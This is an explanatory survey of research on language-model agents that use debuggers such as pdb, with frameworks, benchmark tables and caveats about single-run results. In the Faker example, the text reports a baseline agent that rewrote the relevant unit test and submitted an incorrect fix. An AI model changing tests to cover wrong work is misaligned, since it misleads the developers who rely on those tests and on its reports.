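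The developer's expectation can also be wrong. In the Alice study, 7 of the 24 questions that Whyline users asked were about something that hadn't happened the way they thought, and the Whyline could show them this from the recording. By contrast, ChatDBG's instructions tell the model that the cause is probably in the developer's code and that a failed assertion is correct. This is sensible for student programs with reliable tests, but it makes a wrong explanation more likely when the test is wrong.

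The developer also has to judge the answer, and the Robin study suggests that people don't always do this well. Copilot Chat often proposed a fix, such as catching the exception and raising a clearer one, before anyone had found the cause. Most participants rejected these fixes, one complaining that they treated the symptoms rather than the disease. But five of the sixteen, none of them experts, sometimes accepted one. Levin and colleagues are more optimistic, and cite earlier research suggesting that correct repair hints help more than misleading ones harm. Both could be true, since the developers who most need an explanation usually have the most trouble checking it.

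ChatDBG makes its answers easier to check by printing every command and its output. A developer can see that `x` was `None`, for example, and treat the rest of the answer as a hypothesis. But an answer based on correct values and accurate general knowledge can still be wrong about the fix.

In one of Levin and colleagues' examples, a student program takes a sample of 30 marbles, draws five new samples from it at random, and asserts that the average share of blue marbles is close to 0.7. The assertion failed because the average was 0.747. ChatDBG first suggested checking whether 0.7 was the right value. The developer calculated the share in the original sample and reported that it was exactly 0.7. ChatDBG then concluded that five samples were too few and recommended 1,000 or more. Levin and colleagues present this as a correct conclusion that drew on knowledge from outside the program.

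The statistics are right, but the assertion would almost certainly still fail after the fix. It uses NumPy's `isclose`, which by default would accept a difference of only about 0.000007 here, and with 1,000 samples the average would typically still be off by about 0.003. The program also needs a looser tolerance, but ChatDBG had instructed the model to assume that the assertion was correct. Rerunning the program with the fix would reveal the problem in seconds, but ChatDBG leaves that step to the developer.

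## debug-gym and SWE-PDB: pdb as an agent's tool

An agent that repairs bugs unaided has nobody to rerun the program for it, so researchers first gave language models the results of running their code. In Self-Debugging, introduced by Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, a model writes a program, the program is run on the available tests, and the model receives the results with a request for a fix. For `report.py`, the feedback would be that the test expected "3 judges, mean 8.5" and got "2 judges, mean 8.5". In some variants the model also explains its code or traces the execution in words. Self-Debugging raised accuracy by up to 12%, but the traced values were the model's own predictions and could be wrong. LDB (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) uses real values. It splits a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches, and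 records the variables after each block while a failing test runs. The model then judges which blocks behaved as intended. For `report.py`, the record would show a list of three scores before the call on line 6 and two after it. LDB improved on its baseline by up to 9.8%. The model doesn't control the execution in either method, since Self-Debugging uses a test runner and LDB uses a fixed recording procedure.

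AutoSD (Kang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model choose where to inspect the program. Following Zeller's method, described in the section on IDE debuggers, the model writes a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment, which can be a short debugger script that stops at a given line and prints a given expression. AutoSD runs the script and returns the output. The model then accepts or rejects the hypothesis, and either tries another or writes a patch. The debugging session has ended by the time the model sees the value, so it can't step onward from the breakpoint. The written hypotheses also explain the patch to people. In a study with 20 participants, those who saw the explanations judged patches more accurately on five of six real bugs, in about the same time.

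### The environment

Microsoft researchers released debug-gym in March 2025 to give a model control of a live pdb session. *debug-gym* (2025) describes a text environment in which an agent can explore a codebase and debug it interactively. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a "gym" is a simulated setting in which a program takes actions, sees the results and learns from them. debug-gym can be used for this kind of training, but the first experiments only tested existing models in it.

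The agent had five tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `eval` | Runs the tests and returns their output |
| `view` | Opens a source file |
| `listdir` | Lists the files in a directory |
| `pdb` | Sends one command to a pdb session and returns the reply |
| `rewrite` | Replaces a range of lines in a file |

On each turn, the agent receives structured text with the state of its workspace, such as the directory tree, the file it has open, the latest test output and the current breakpoints. It replies with one command in a simple text syntax. On `report.py`, with a test that expects three judges, the agent might send the following commands, one per turn:

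```
eval
view report.py
pdb b report.py:7
pdb c
pdb p scores
rewrite report.py 2:3 <c>    kept = sorted(scores)[1:]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)</c>
eval
```

The first `eval` returns the failed test. The three pdb commands set a breakpoint after the call on line 6, run to it and print `[8, 9]`, which is one score short. The agent then rewrites lines 2 and 3 and runs the tests again.

debug-gym takes care of some of the problems that an agent has with plain pdb. It can keep a set of breakpoints and restore them whenever a new pdb session starts, so the agent doesn't have to set them again after every test run. When a rewrite adds or removes lines, debug-gym moves the breakpoints below the edit to match. It can also print the source code around the current line after each pdb command, which saves the agent a call. Every `step` or `p` still takes a full call to the model, though.

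According to Microsoft's *Debug-gym*, debug-gym doesn't restrict the model's pdb commands as ChatDBG does, but instead runs the whole program inside a Docker container. That suits an unattended agent better, because any damage the agent does to the program stays in a container that the experimenter can throw away.

### Three benchmarks

The researchers tested their agents on three sets of tasks. The first, from the coding assistant Aider, consists of small exercises in which the model writes or completes a function. A failing test is often enough to find the mistake in a short function, so a debugger can add little on these tasks.

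The second, Mini-nightmare, is a set of ten short buggy scripts that the researchers chose because people would find them easier to debug with interactive tools. Microsoft Research's *debug-gym* (2025) gives the example of a shopping cart written for Python 2. In Python 2, `round` rounded halves away from zero, so `round(2.5)` gave 3. Python 3 rounds halves to the nearest even number, so the same call gives 2. The code looks right to anyone who remembers the old behaviour, and the error appears only with certain prices. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet suspected the rounding, tested this in pdb, and then imported a library that rounds as the program's author intended.

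The agent debugged this well, forming a hypothesis and then testing it, which is the sequence AutoSD imposes by design. But it hardly needed a debugger, since running `print(round(2.5))` in a one-line script would have answered the question just as well. Mini-nightmare also has only ten scripts, so each one accounts for ten percentage points of the score, and the set is more useful for observing how agents behave than for ranking them.

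The third benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, is the most informative of the three because the agent has to search a large codebase, and the cause of a failure is often far from the test that reveals it. However, debug-gym's agents had an advantage over ordinary SWE-bench agents because they were told to make a given set of tests pass and could run those tests with `eval`, while ordinary agents never see them. The results are therefore useful for comparing debug-gym's agents with each other, but they aren't comparable to scores on the public leaderboard.

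### Three agents

The experiment compared three versions of one simple agent:

- The `rewrite` agent had every tool except pdb.
- The `debug` agent had all five tools from the start.
- The `debug(5)` agent got pdb only after its fifth rewrite.

The programmers in the experiment that Siegmund and colleagues describe used the debugger only for bugs they couldn't solve without it, and the `debug(5)` agent works similarly. It doesn't start a debugging session for an easy bug that it fixes in its first two or three attempts, but if it is still failing after five rewrites, it probably needs more information.

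The prompts were short. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about language models, found them in the project's code. They set the goal of passing the tests, mention the debugger where the agent has one, ask for a single command each time, and tell the model to be concise and not to overthink. They don't explain when a breakpoint is worth the effort or how to choose one, so the experiment mostly measured what the models already knew about using pdb.

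### Results on SWE-bench Lite

The researchers ran the agents with nine language models. The table has the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks that four of them solved.

| Model | `rewrite` agent | `debug` agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% |

With pdb, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 34 more tasks than without it, and o1-preview's score nearly tripled. Delaying pdb raised Claude's score slightly more, to 52.1% with the `debug(5)` agent.

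GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, by contrast, solved fewer tasks with pdb than without it. The report also lists Llama 3.3 70B among the models that early access to pdb harmed, but its results show Llama's solve rate rising from 2.4% to 4.0%, a difference of only about five tasks.

Access to pdb may have caused the losses by giving an agent more ways to waste its turns. A model that steps through irrelevant code, or sets a breakpoint on a line that never runs, uses calls it could have used for another rewrite and fills its context with unhelpful output. GPT-4o can write a reasonable patch after reading an error message, so wasted turns can keep it from fixing bugs it would otherwise have fixed. This would also explain why the delayed version helped Claude, since that version withholds the debugger on bugs that don't need it.

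The gains for the three stronger models are too large to be luck, but the extra 3.7 points Claude got from delaying pdb are less certain. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) ran each of their own agents three times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 points. Scores would normally vary more on a smaller set such as Lite, so Claude's eleven-task gap could come partly from chance.

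Microsoft presented the results as promising and charted the most promising ones. It later went further in a description of the project, claiming that agents with debugging tools "significantly outperform those without". This is true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-preview and o3-mini, but not of GPT-4o.

### What the baseline lacked

The `rewrite` agent was also a weak baseline. Agentless (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a fixed sequence of prompts with no debugger, solved 32% of the same 300 tasks with GPT-4o, without seeing the grading tests. That is slightly more than o1-preview solved with pdb, and three times the 10.7% it solved without pdb. Since o1-preview was generally a stronger model than GPT-4o, its low score without pdb probably reflects a scaffold that suited it badly. If so, pdb helped partly by making up for the scaffold.

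The most obvious gap was the lack of a shell, so the `rewrite` agent couldn't write an execution probe. It could do print debugging only by adding statements with `rewrite` and removing them later. The `debug` agent could use pdb to inspect variables and run any other Python expression, including calls to the project's functions with arguments it chose.

pdb therefore gave the agent two things at once, which were control over a paused program and a general way to run code. The experiment can't separate them. Most coding agents already have the second through their shell, so the 11 points that Claude gained are better read as the value of being able to investigate at all than as the value of breakpoints and stepping. The project's public repository now includes a shell tool and a search tool, which would make for a fairer baseline. Magnuson and colleagues compared pdb directly with a shell,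 and found that the shell did better.

### Why the models used pdb badly

Even the best agent failed on about half of the tasks. Microsoft attributes this to the scarcity of training data that records a sequence of decisions, such as the steps of a debugging session. Programmers publish their code, their fixes and their questions about error messages, but they rarely publish the commands they typed into pdb and their reasons for typing them. A model can therefore learn what every pdb command does from the documentation but have few examples of someone choosing the right one.

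Magnuson and colleagues similarly take debug-gym's results as evidence that even the strongest models struggle to make full use of pdb's commands. But scarce training data doesn't fully explain the results. Debugging sessions should have been rare in the training data of all nine models, yet some did much better with pdb and others did worse. General ability must also matter. A stronger model can probably work out a sensible sequence of commands without having seen many examples, much as a programmer who has never used GDB can manage after reading its manual.

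Another possible explanation for low use of the debugger is that the models were right to avoid it. If one test run or a careful reading of the code will reveal the bug, setting breakpoints wastes calls. Counting pdb commands therefore can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know how to use the tool from one that has correctly decided not to.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is lack of practice, training a model on debugging sessions should make it use pdb more and fix more bugs. If the debugger is not worth using, training might increase the use of pdb but wouldn't improve the repairs.

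### SWE-PDB and training

In *SWE-PDB*, published at the software testing conference ISSTA, Liu, Hu and Xia (2026) gave models access to pdb and taught them to use it through agentic training, in which a model learns from whole sessions of tool use instead of isolated pieces of text. Magnuson and colleagues report that before training, the models made little use of the commands that inspect a running program, and that training significantly improved both how effectively they used the tools and how well they performed.

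This supports the lack-of-practice explanation. The untrained models had the same debugger and commands, so their low use of pdb at the start can't have been because it lacked something they needed. Repairs also improved along with tool use, which the other explanation doesn't predict.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from pdb. Agentic training on bug-fixing sessions also gives a model practice at finding the right file, reading test output, writing a patch that applies cleanly and knowing when to stop. These skills would raise an agent's score even without a debugger. To isolate the effect of pdb, the experimenters would need to train a second copy of the model for as long on the same bugs, with a shell in place of pdb. If the copy with pdb did better, the difference could be attributed to the debugger, whereas equal improvement would suggest that training on repair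 helps and the choice of tool matters little.

The same problem affects comparisons between models not trained for the experiment. Companies train their models on particular tools and mostly don't publish the details. Magnuson and colleagues list this among the main limits of their comparison of pdb with a shell. One of their two models, Nemotron-3-Ultra, was trained for agentic tasks on public data sources that included SWE-bench Verified, so some of its skill with the shell may come from practising on the benchmark itself. A model that has trained for thousands of sessions in a shell and none in pdb will do better with the shell, even if pdb is the better tool for a model that knows both. Magnuson and colleagues plan to train their models on pdb and repeat the experiment.

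Habits from training also affect the names that models use for tools. The models in that experiment sometimes called a tool by the wrong name, such as `search_replace` when the tool was `replace_text`. The experimenters registered those names as aliases for the right tool, which made the calls succeed without any retraining. Developers who use a commercial model and can't train it can usually only adapt the tool to the model's habits, and the same approach could help with a debugger.

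### Making debugging data

If recordings of debugging sessions are scarce, researchers can produce them by automatically running a debugger on a large collection of Python code and saving each command with the state that follows it. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) does this to train a language model that imitates a debugger. The model receives a program and a command, such as a step or a breakpoint, and predicts what a real debugger would report, without running the program.

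The method treats a debugger as a Markov decision process, a standard way in reinforcement learning to describe a system that changes in response to actions. In general, such a process consists of:

- *S*, the set of possible states, here the states of the paused program
- *A*, the set of actions, here the debugger's commands
- *P*: *S* × *A* → *S*, a rule that gives the next state for each state and action
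- *R*: *S* × *A* → ℝ, a reward that scores each action in each state
- *s*₀, the possible starting points

In `report.py`, one state is a pause at line 2 of `trimmed_mean` with `scores` equal to `[4, 8, 9]`. The action is to step over the line. The next state is a pause at line 3 with `scores` equal to `[8, 9]`. Python determines *P*, since running the line always has the same effect on the same list. The model is trained on many such steps until it can predict the next state.

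The neural debugger leaves out *R* because it aims only to predict states, so its training data don't show which commands were worth giving. Stepping through `min` and stopping at the line with the bug are equally good examples of how a debugger behaves. A model trained this way should get better at predicting what code does. It might notice the shortened list in `report.py` without running anything, and then it would need a real debugger less often. But it wouldn't learn where to put a breakpoint, which is the skill that debug-gym's agents seemed to lack.

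Learning that skill requires sessions in which the commands serve a purpose and the outcome is known. Microsoft makes this point about its own plans. In interactive debugging, each action produces feedback that should influence the next, so the training data must include the problem description and the whole sequence of actions that led to the solution. debug-gym can generate such sessions, since the tests reveal whether the repair worked. However, a pass or fail doesn't show which actions helped. An agent might print twenty irrelevant variables, guess the fix from the error message and pass, and the training would then reward the useless commands along with the good guess. A small penalty for each call would discourage this, but it could also teach the agent to skip the debugger when it needs it.

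Microsoft planned to train a model that would run the debugger, gather the relevant facts and pass them to a second model that writes the fix. The first model could be small even if the second is large and expensive, which would cut costs because most calls in a debugging session are simple ones such as `next` and `p`. The large model would see only the findings, not the hundreds of lines of pdb output behind them. The work can also be split without training a model, as InspectCoder and Debug2Fix do by giving a separate agent its own prompt and debugger tools.

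## InspectCoder and Debug2Fix: a separate agent for debugging

debug-gym's agents had pdb in the same list of tools as everything else, and every pdb command and reply joined the same conversation as the source code, the test output and the edits. InspectCoder and Debug2Fix give the debugger to a second agent instead. That agent investigates in a conversation of its own and returns a short written answer to the agent that writes the fix.

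### Why the main agent doesn't hold the debugger

A debugging session produces a lot of text, and most of it is useless once the agent knows the cause of the bug. Using the invented values from the first section (a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, and 500 more with each call), suppose an agent makes 40 calls before it spends 20 on the debugger. Its prompts are already 30,000 tokens long, so the 20 debugger calls use 695,000 input tokens, and each later call includes another 10,000 tokens of old pdb output. A subagent that starts from a fresh prompt of 10,000 tokens uses 295,000 for the same 20 calls, and the main conversation grows by only one question and one answer. Caching narrows the difference in price, but without a subagent the old output would still take up room in the context window.

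The drawback is that a subagent starts with only what the main agent tells it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises telling the subagent the exact question, which files and tools it may use, what form the answer should take and when to stop, and it warns against delegating "fix everything". For debugging, the main agent usually also has to tell the subagent what the program should have done. A ChatDBG user supplies this information by asking a specific question.

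A debugger is also harder to operate than a coding agent's other tools. The effect of `next` or `p scores` depends on where the program has paused, whereas a file search gives the same result whatever the agent did before it. *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models connected directly to pdb gave commands that didn't fit the state of the session, such as setting breakpoints in post-mortem mode, where a breakpoint does nothing until the program restarts. The models then got stuck in loops of errors, and pdb's long output confused them further.

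Agents may not use a debugger even when it works well. In *Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026), a main agent given simplified debugger tools alongside its usual ones called them on only 17 of 186 Java bugs. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models opened an optional debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs. A subagent helps because it has little else to do, but the main agent still has to decide to call it.

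### InspectCoder's two agents

InspectCoder, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, appeared as a preprint in October 2025. SPLASH (2026) lists a talk on it a year later at OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages and software. InspectCoder repairs short, faulty programs written by a language model. It receives the task description, the faulty code and a failing test, so it doesn't have to search a repository or interpret a vague bug report.

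One agent, the Program Inspector, looks for the cause, and another, the Patch Coder, writes the fix. The Inspector has four actions:

- `set_breakpoint(line)` marks a line. The breakpoint disappears after the program has paused there once, so the Inspector doesn't have to clear it.
- `control_execution(cmd)` either continues to the next breakpoint or restarts the program.
- `interact_code(code)` runs any Python code inside the paused program. An error in that code doesn't end the session.
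- `propose_repair(plan)` ends the investigation with the cause and a suggested fix.

There are no commands for stepping. The Inspector moves through the program by setting breakpoints, and it can send several actions in one reply. For `report.py`, it might send these:

```
set_breakpoint(6)
set_breakpoint(7)
control_execution("continue")
interact_code("print(scores)")
control_execution("continue")
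interact_code("print(scores)")
```

The output would include `[4, 8, 9]` and then `[8, 9]`, after a single model call. An agent that sent the commands from the pdb section one at a time needed ten calls. The Inspector can't change its plan halfway through a batch, but it can read the results and send another batch.

The Patch Coder receives the Inspector's plan, the task, the code, the error and a history of earlier attempts. It writes a new version and runs the tests. If any fail, the first failing test goes back to the Inspector for a new investigation. InspectCoder stops after five patches and limits the Inspector to 20 rounds of reasoning.

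InspectWare, a layer between the Inspector and pdb, keeps track of the session details that a person using pdb would have to remember. It records whether the program is starting, paused, stopped by an error, in post-mortem mode or finished, and it rejects commands that don't fit the current state and explains why. It also adds the call stack, the current line and the active breakpoints to the Inspector's prompt, so the model doesn't have to work out its position from earlier output.

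The Inspector's prompt also contains worked examples of debugging. Wang and colleagues added them because models have seen few recorded debugging sessions in training. Microsoft gives the same explanation for the weak results in debug-gym.

### Changing values in a paused program

In Zeller's method, the last experiment on `report.py` required editing line 2 and rerunning the program. The Inspector can often test a fix without editing the file, by changing the state of the paused program.

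This is easiest when the program lacks a step. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a program crashed while converting text to integers with `map(int, T1)`. The Inspector paused before that line, printed `T1` and got `(('1', '2', '3'),)`, a tuple inside another tuple. `int` was therefore receiving the whole inner tuple instead of one piece of text. The Inspector flattened `T1` by running `T1 = list(itertools.chain(*T1))` and let the program continue. The program finished without an error, and the Inspector proposed flattening `T1` before the conversion.

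If an existing line is wrong, continuing doesn't help, because the program will run the faulty line anyway. The Inspector then tries the replacement inside the pause. In `report.py`, it could stop at line 2 and run this:

```python
kept = sorted(scores)[1:]
print(sum(kept) / len(kept), scores)
```

The output is `8.5 [4, 8, 9]`, so the new code computes the right mean and leaves the list alone.

InspectWare needs its own version of pdb's `interact` command for this. The original runs code in a separate namespace, so giving `T1` a new value there would not change the variable in the paused program.

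The Inspector can easily discard a wrong guess. In another example, a test expected an empty table with two named columns, but the program produced one with no columns. The Inspector added the column names and resumed the program, but the test still failed. It then restarted the program, which discarded the change, and found that the expected columns also had a particular data type. An agent that edits files has to undo its failed experiments itself. Wang and colleagues saw SWE-agent, a coding agent that works through shell commands, damage files with faulty replacements and then use its steps to restore them.

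These experiments can mislead, though, because changing a value late in a program confirms that the value matters but doesn't show how it went wrong. Suppose the Inspector paused at line 7 of `report.py` and set `scores` to `[4, 8, 9]`. The test would pass, which fits both a fault in line 2 and the bad repair that prints `len(scores) + 1`.

### InspectCoder's results

Wang and colleagues built their benchmarks from the wrong answers that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max gave to two sets of programming problems. They left out trivial mistakes and bugs that only hidden tests could reveal. BigCodeBench-R has 607 bugs, mostly in programs that call several outside libraries, and LiveCodeBench-R has 151 bugs in answers to competition problems. The table shows the share of bugs that each system repaired with the same model, including versions of InspectCoder with one part missing.

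| System | BigCodeBench-R | LiveCodeBench-R |
|---|---|---|
| InspectCoder | 67.9% | 12.6% |
| No changing of values | 63.9% | 11.3% |
| No reading of values at breakpoints | 61.1% | 9.3% |
| No debugger; a model imagines its output | 58.9% | 7.9% |
| Plain pdb in place of InspectWare | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| LDB, recording values after each block | 64.6% | 7.9% |
| SWE-agent | 51.4% | 5.3% |

Replacing InspectWare with plain pdb cut the number of repairs on BigCodeBench-R from 412 to about 156. A model with no debugger, which only imagined pdb's replies, repaired more than twice as many bugs as the version with plain pdb. Debugger calls that go wrong use up the Inspector's limited rounds and probably lead it to give the Patch Coder a bad plan.

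This version still had two agents, so giving the debugger to a separate agent isn't enough if that agent has to manage a raw pdb session. Wang and colleagues didn't test a single agent with InspectWare. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the layer around pdb than for the split between agents.

The gains over other methods are smaller. InspectCoder repaired 20 more bugs than LDB on BigCodeBench-R and 7 more on LiveCodeBench-R. Wang and colleagues report an improvement of 5.10% to 60.37%, but the larger percentage comes from the set where InspectCoder repaired only 19 of 151 bugs. Magnuson and colleagues point out that the comparison uses a single run of each system. A second run could easily shrink a gap of seven bugs, but the drop with plain pdb is much too large to be due to chance.

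On LiveCodeBench-R, Wang and colleagues also ran the systems with three other models, again once each. DeepSeek-V3 repaired 24.5% of the bugs with InspectCoder and 17.9% with LDB. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, InspectCoder repaired about four more bugs than the best alternative, and with GPT-4o it repaired one more. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would make fewer and different mistakes.

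On BigCodeBench-R, InspectCoder spent an average of 122 seconds and 2.2 cents per bug, compared with 194 seconds and 2.3 cents for LDB, partly because InspectCoder needed fewer patches.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the debugger. Almost half of the Inspector's actions on BigCodeBench-R were calls to `interact_code`, which can do most of what an execution probe does. SWE-agent could have written probes in its shell and did much worse, but it was designed for finding bugs in large repositories rather than correcting one function. A fairer baseline would be an inspector with the same prompt and a plain Python interpreter.

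### Debug2Fix: asking a question

Garg and Huang, who work at Microsoft, designed Debug2Fix for whole repositories in Java and Python. The main agent is an ordinary coding agent with a shell, search and editing tools. It gets one more tool, which calls a Debug Subagent. For `report.py`, the call might look like this:

```json
{"name": "debug_subagent", "arguments": {
  "question": "What does scores contain before and after line 6?",
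  "test": "test_report.py::test_three_judges"}}
```

The main agent asks the question in ordinary language and provides a test for the subagent to run. It can also name a file, lines for the first breakpoints and variables to watch. The subagent's instructions mention four kinds of question: what value a variable has, whether the program reaches a line, why a condition is true and where an exception comes from.

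To find the answer, the subagent has four debugger tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `debug_start_session` | Builds the project, starts the test, connects the debugger and sets the first breakpoints |
| `debug_control` | Continues, or steps into, over or out of a call |
| `debug_inspect` | Reads variables, the call stack and the fields of objects, and evaluates expressions |
| `debug_breakpoint` | Sets, removes and lists breakpoints, on lines or on methods |

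The first tool performs the most steps. To debug a Java test, a programmer compiles the project, starts the test so that it waits for a debugger, waits until it is ready for a connection, attaches JDB (Java's command-line debugger) and sets breakpoints. An early version of Debug2Fix had a separate tool for each step, and the agent often ran into timeouts and race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. Garg and Huang then combined the steps into one atomic call, so the agent can't carry out only some of them or get the order wrong. The call also sets a breakpoint at the start of the test method by default, so the program pauses even if the agent doesn't know where to look.

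`debug_breakpoint` accepts method names because models make fewer mistakes with them than with line numbers. After each step, `debug_control` returns the surrounding code and shows which lines have breakpoints. The subagent can also search and read source files, but it can't edit them. If the subagent hasn't finished after 25 steps, Debug2Fix tells it to answer with what it has found so far.

The answer always has four fields: the question, a direct answer, the evidence and the location. For the call above, the direct answer would be that `scores` goes from `[4, 8, 9]` to `[8, 9]`. The evidence would be those two values with the lines where the subagent read them, and the location would be `report.py:6`. The main agent can compare the direct answer with the evidence, but it sees only the values the subagent reports.

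### The rule that blocks edits

The main agent's prompt recommends asking the subagent about a bug before fixing it and again afterwards. On Java bugs, the models called the subagent at least once in 65% to 70% of tasks. On Python bugs, the rate varied much more between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it in only 8% of tasks. Garg and Huang suspect that some models are confident of fixing Python bugs by reading the code or by print debugging, which is probably how they learned to fix them.

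Debug2Fix therefore has an optional rule that turns off the file-editing tools until the main agent has called the subagent once. The main agent can still read and search the code. With the rule, all three models called the subagent in about 99% of the Java tasks.

The rule is crude because an agent that has already identified a misspelt variable name from the error message must still start a debugging session before correcting it. Garg and Huang acknowledge this and suggest that a practical agent should decide case by case when to apply the rule, but they haven't built one that does.

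### One bug, two agents

Garg and Huang illustrate the difference with issue 2154 in Faker, a Python library that generates fake names, dates and other data for testing. After an update, a user who passed `end_datetime="-1w"` to get a random time up to one week ago got an error. Faker measures times in seconds from the start of 1970, and the traceback showed that it was trying to pick a random number from a range that started at 0 and ended at −604,800. The range was empty because its end came before its start.

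Faker works out "-1w" by subtracting a week from the current time, which it gets from the method `_safe_now()`. On one path through the code, that method returned January 1, 1970 instead. One week before that is a Unix timestamp of −604,800 seconds. The method is deep in Faker's class hierarchy, far from the line that raised the error.

The agent without a subagent alternated between editing files and running shell commands to print values. It never found the source of the wrong date. It then rewrote the unit test for this behaviour and submitted an incorrect fix.

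With Debug2Fix, the main agent asked the subagent for the root cause. The subagent set a breakpoint in the test script, stepped into the calls and read the variables. When it reached `_safe_now()`, the return value `datetime(1970, 1, 1)` revealed the cause, and the main agent then wrote the correct fix.

A single `print` of the same return value would have been enough, and the number in the traceback was already a clue, since a week has 604,800 seconds. But the first agent didn't know where to put a `print`. The subagent could start from the test and follow the calls down without knowing the method's name. Stepping has its clearest advantage over a probe in this situation. Garg and Huang chose the example, though, and the first agent might have found the bug on another attempt.

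### Debug2Fix's results

GitBug-Java contains bugs from 55 open-source Java projects, and Garg and Huang used the 186 bugs they could run. They compared the plain agent with three versions: one whose main agent had the four debugger tools itself, one with the subagent, and one with the subagent and the editing rule. The table gives the share of bugs each agent fixed in a single run.

| Version | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
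|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger tools in the main agent | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Subagent and editing rule | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

With the full setup, GPT-5 fixed 24 more bugs and Haiku fixed 21 more. Haiku, the cheaper of the two Claude models, also did better with this setup than Sonnet did without the subagent.

Since there was only one run, some of the gains could be due to chance. If Debug2Fix's agents vary about as much as the ones that Magnuson and colleagues ran three times each, the gap between two runs on 186 bugs would typically move by 1.5 to 3 points by chance. The gains in the bottom row are well beyond that range, but the 2.3 points that Sonnet gained from the subagent without the rule are within it.

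Direct access to the debugger tools made no difference for GPT-5 and Haiku and lowered Sonnet's score by 11 points. Garg and Huang looked through the runs (apparently Sonnet's) and found that the agent fixed 14 of the 17 bugs on which it used a debugger tool, while the plain agent fixed 11 of the same 17. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the debugger distracted Sonnet. The drop must have come from bugs where it never opened the debugger. The longer tool list may have led it to choose worse among the other tools, or something else may have differed between the runs. Repeating the runs would help to tell which.

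The editing rule added more than the subagent did for GPT-5 and both Claude models. For GPT-5, the subagent alone added 3.8 points and the rule another 9.1. This is odd if the benefit comes simply from using the debugger, because the models were already calling the subagent in about two thirds of tasks without the rule. They may have skipped it on the bugs they misjudged as easy, or called it only after a few failed edits had misled them.

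The gain may instead come from having to investigate at all before editing. Garg and Huang didn't test a rule requiring the agent to run some code of its own before its first edit, or a subagent with a shell in place of a debugger. Either test would have shown how much of the gain depends on breakpoints and stepping. In a one-run trial by Magnuson and colleagues, a similar subagent solved fewer tasks than an agent with only a shell.

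For Python, Garg and Huang used 400 tasks from SWE-Bench-Live, a collection of recent GitHub issues that models are less likely to have seen in training. They ran each version once, without the editing rule.

| Model | Plain agent | With the subagent | Tasks in which it called the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.2% | 36.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3% | 38.5% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 40.4% | 8.1% |

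The models that called the subagent more often gained more, as one would expect if it helps. With only three models this is only suggestive, and GPT-5 also started from the lowest score, so it had the most room to improve. Nobody knows how the editing rule would affect results on these tasks, where Sonnet almost never chose to debug.

### What the subagent costs

The main agent and the subagent together used more tokens than the plain agent, but the difference depended heavily on the model. These are the averages per Java bug, with the editing rule on:

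| Model | Plain agent | Main agent | Subagent | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 347,000 | 645,000 | 350,000 | +187% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,550,000 | 1,750,000 | 619,000 | +53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,220,000 | 978,000 | 396,000 | +13% |

With the subagent, Sonnet's main agent used a fifth fewer tokens, but the subagent used more tokens than it saved. GPT-5's total nearly tripled, partly because the plain GPT-5 agent used so few tokens. When GPT-5's main agent had the debugger tools itself, it used 802,000 tokens per bug, about a fifth fewer than with the subagent and the rule, but it fixed only about as many bugs as the plain agent.

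These figures leave out the computing cost of building the projects and running the debugger.

The subagent also needs a project that builds. Garg and Huang examined 50 of GPT-5's failures on GitBug-Java with the editing rule, and in 36% of them the debugging session never started, usually because of a build problem. In the next most common failure, the subagent gave the right answer but the main agent still wrote the wrong fix. Better debugger tools won't help with that. Parnin and Orso saw something similar when programmers looked at the faulty line and kept searching.

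### SWE-Doctor: a written diagnosis

The main agent in Debug2Fix decides what to ask and when. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the order of steps in advance. It works from a bug report, without a failing test, so it first lists the behaviours the report asks for and writes a test for each. A debugging agent then runs these tests in a pdb session that stays open between commands and fills in a diagnosis record. The record contains the suspected location, the symptom, how the failure spread, the values observed, other code that a change might affect and a suggested fix. SWE-Doctor rejects a diagnosis if the agent hasn't collected any evidence from running the code. A separate agent, mini-SWE-agent, then reads the records and writes the patch.

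SWE-Doctor beat mini-SWE-agent alone with all five models that Guo and colleagues tried. On 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro, the average resolve rate rose from 50.5% to 59.4%, and the cost per bug rose from $0.52 to $0.64. The gain in resolve rate ranged from 1 point with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, the average rose by only 2 points, from 73.7% to 75.7%, while the cost nearly doubled. These figures appear to come from one run per model. Guo and colleagues also ran both systems five times on 50 SWE-bench Pro bugs with GPT-5.4-mini. SWE-Doctor averaged 54.0% and mini-SWE-agent 42.4%, each with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so run-to-run variation does not explain the advantage on those bugs.

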